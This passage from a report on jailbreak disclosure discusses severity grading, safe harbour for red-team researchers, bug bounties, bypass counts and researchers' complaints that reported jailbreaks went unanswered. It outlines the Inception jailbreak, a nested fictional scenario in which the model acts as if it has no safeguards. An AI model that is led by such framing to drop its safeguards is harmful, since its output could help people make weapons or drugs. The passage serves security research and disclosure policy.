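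In the present-day version, someone uses a jailbreak to get the same answer from a current model. Log4Shell is now famous and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0. The model behaves the same way in both versions, but the tools available to everyone else have improved.

The grade can therefore fall without any repair. Suppose someone jailbreaks a model in January and uses it to find a flaw that no other tool can find, and in June a rival releases a model that finds the same flaw on request. A new assessment would then give the jailbreak a lower grade, even if the first model's provider had done nothing. The same technique might still reveal the next flaw that only the first model can find, so a low grade for one finding is weak evidence about the technique behind it.

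### Who does the grading

A company that grades the severity of its own models' jailbreaks has an incentive to rate them too low. Anthropic has promised to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify the government about them, and share its new safeguards so that others can test them. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak already causing devastating damage to power grids or banks, it says it will start adding preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

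CNAS wants a larger role for the government, with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency receiving reports, reproducing each attack and its variants, and trying them on models from across the industry. Officials could then test for themselves whether other models could do the same, the claim at the centre of the Fable 5 dispute, instead of relying on the accused company. The response could range from a routine repair to identity checks or, in the worst cases, closing public access.

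The same process would authorise public disclosure, which could prevent a dangerous prompt from spreading before a repair is ready. But it could also give officials a say over what independent researchers publish, including findings that embarrass a company or the government.

### Testing a model without an invitation

Hired red teams have permission to attack a model, but most other people don't. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy, for instance, prohibited deliberately jailbreaking its products to get harmful output unless the company had authorised it. Monitoring systems are also unlikely to distinguish an honest researcher from an attacker, because both send long series of harmful requests and reword them after each refusal. A researcher who finds a serious weakness may therefore lose the account needed to study it.

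In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that AI companies protect good-faith safety research in two ways. A legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue researchers for breaking the usage rules, and a technical one would be a promise not to suspend their accounts. Researchers need the second as much as the first, because a company can close an account without going to court. But attackers could claim the same protection, so a company would have to require researchers to report what they found or have someone check their credentials. Credential checks could exclude independent researchers, as verified-access programmes do.

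Bug bounties solve part of the problem by giving researchers permission in advance to test a defined target. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of the model. Getting Claude to reveal its standing instructions doesn't qualify, and the cybersecurity classifiers don't cover fraud or scams.

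Independent bounty operators also collect jailbreaks. One of them, 0DIN, counted 130 working bypasses for one Anthropic release, 91 for a later one and 11 for the model at the centre of the June dispute. The decline is encouraging, but 0DIN found those 11 on the model's first day, and testers had presumably had longer to find bypasses in the older models. A fair comparison would test each model for the same number of days with the same testers.

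Researchers and companies can also disagree about whether a finding counts as a jailbreak. When Anthropic rejected Pliny the Liberator's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5, it said that a true jailbreak would have to give meaningful assistance, according to SecurityWeek. By that definition, getting a prohibited answer isn't necessarily a jailbreak.

### Reports that went unanswered

Some people who find jailbreaks say that the channels for reporting them don't work. *Anthropic* (2026), published on December 5 by the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr, covers one such complaint. It reports that a researcher and colleagues from the CERT team at Carnegie Mellon University had described seven jailbreaks in July. The jailbreaks got various models to give recipes for Molotov cocktails and methamphetamine, and advice on setting up a plant to enrich uranium for weapons. Claude was vulnerable to two of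 the seven. The researcher told Anthropic, which marked both as "resolved".

A few days before Anthropic's stock-market listing, he retried one of them, a jailbreak called Inception, and says exactly the same prompts still worked on Claude. He says Anthropic didn't answer his reports.

iGuRu.gr links the complaint to an article in the magazine IEEE Spectrum, *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*. The news aggregator AInauten identifies the researcher in that article as Dave Kuszmar, and a directory entry, Ghost's *Research, Analysis, and Opinions on AI and LLMs*, names him as the discoverer of Inception. The complaint therefore almost certainly comes from him.

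CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) had already described Inception in April 2025. The user asks the model to imagine a fictional scenario, then adapts it into a second one in which the model acts as though it has no safeguards. If the identical prompts still worked more than a year and a half later, replaying old attacks should have revealed this, and replaying them is one of the easiest steps in the repair process.

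Anthropic might have fixed the jailbreak on one model and lost the fix in a later one, or closed the report without an effective repair. Or the prompts might always have worked only occasionally, so a few failed attempts made the jailbreak look fixed. The prompts' subjects may explain why the report got low priority, since recipes for Molotov cocktails are easy to find elsewhere, but not why it was marked "resolved".

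Two other complaints from 2026 are similar. In one, according to Antipov, the British researcher in TechCrunch's investigation had tried Anthropic's bug bounty programme and its user-safety team but received only automatic messages. Antipov reports that Anthropic's comments to TechCrunch addressed the safeguards but not the missing replies.

The other finder published a record of 94 days of reports, *Cross-Model Context Inheritance in Anthropic's Claude*. Anthropic classed the report as "feedback and thoughtful suggestions" in one reply and forwarded it to a security team in another. The finder never got an answer from the address that Anthropic's automatic messages recommended for model safety issues. On the 58th day, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which the finder says had the same weakness. Anthropic never restricted the finder's account, although the finder had repeatedly used it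 to produce prohibited content. That helped the research, but it suggests that Anthropic's account monitoring missed the activity or that Anthropic judged it unimportant.

These accounts come from the people who found the jailbreaks, and people whose reports led to a quick repair have less reason to publish their correspondence. Three complaints aren't enough to establish what share of reports Anthropic neglects, or whether its competitors do better.

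In ordinary software security, researchers often give a company about 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it, which pressures the company to act. The British researcher applied similar pressure by taking his method to journalists, and Anthropic commented to them. Someone who found a way to get help with a biological weapon couldn't responsibly publish the prompt, so they would have much less power to make a silent company respond.
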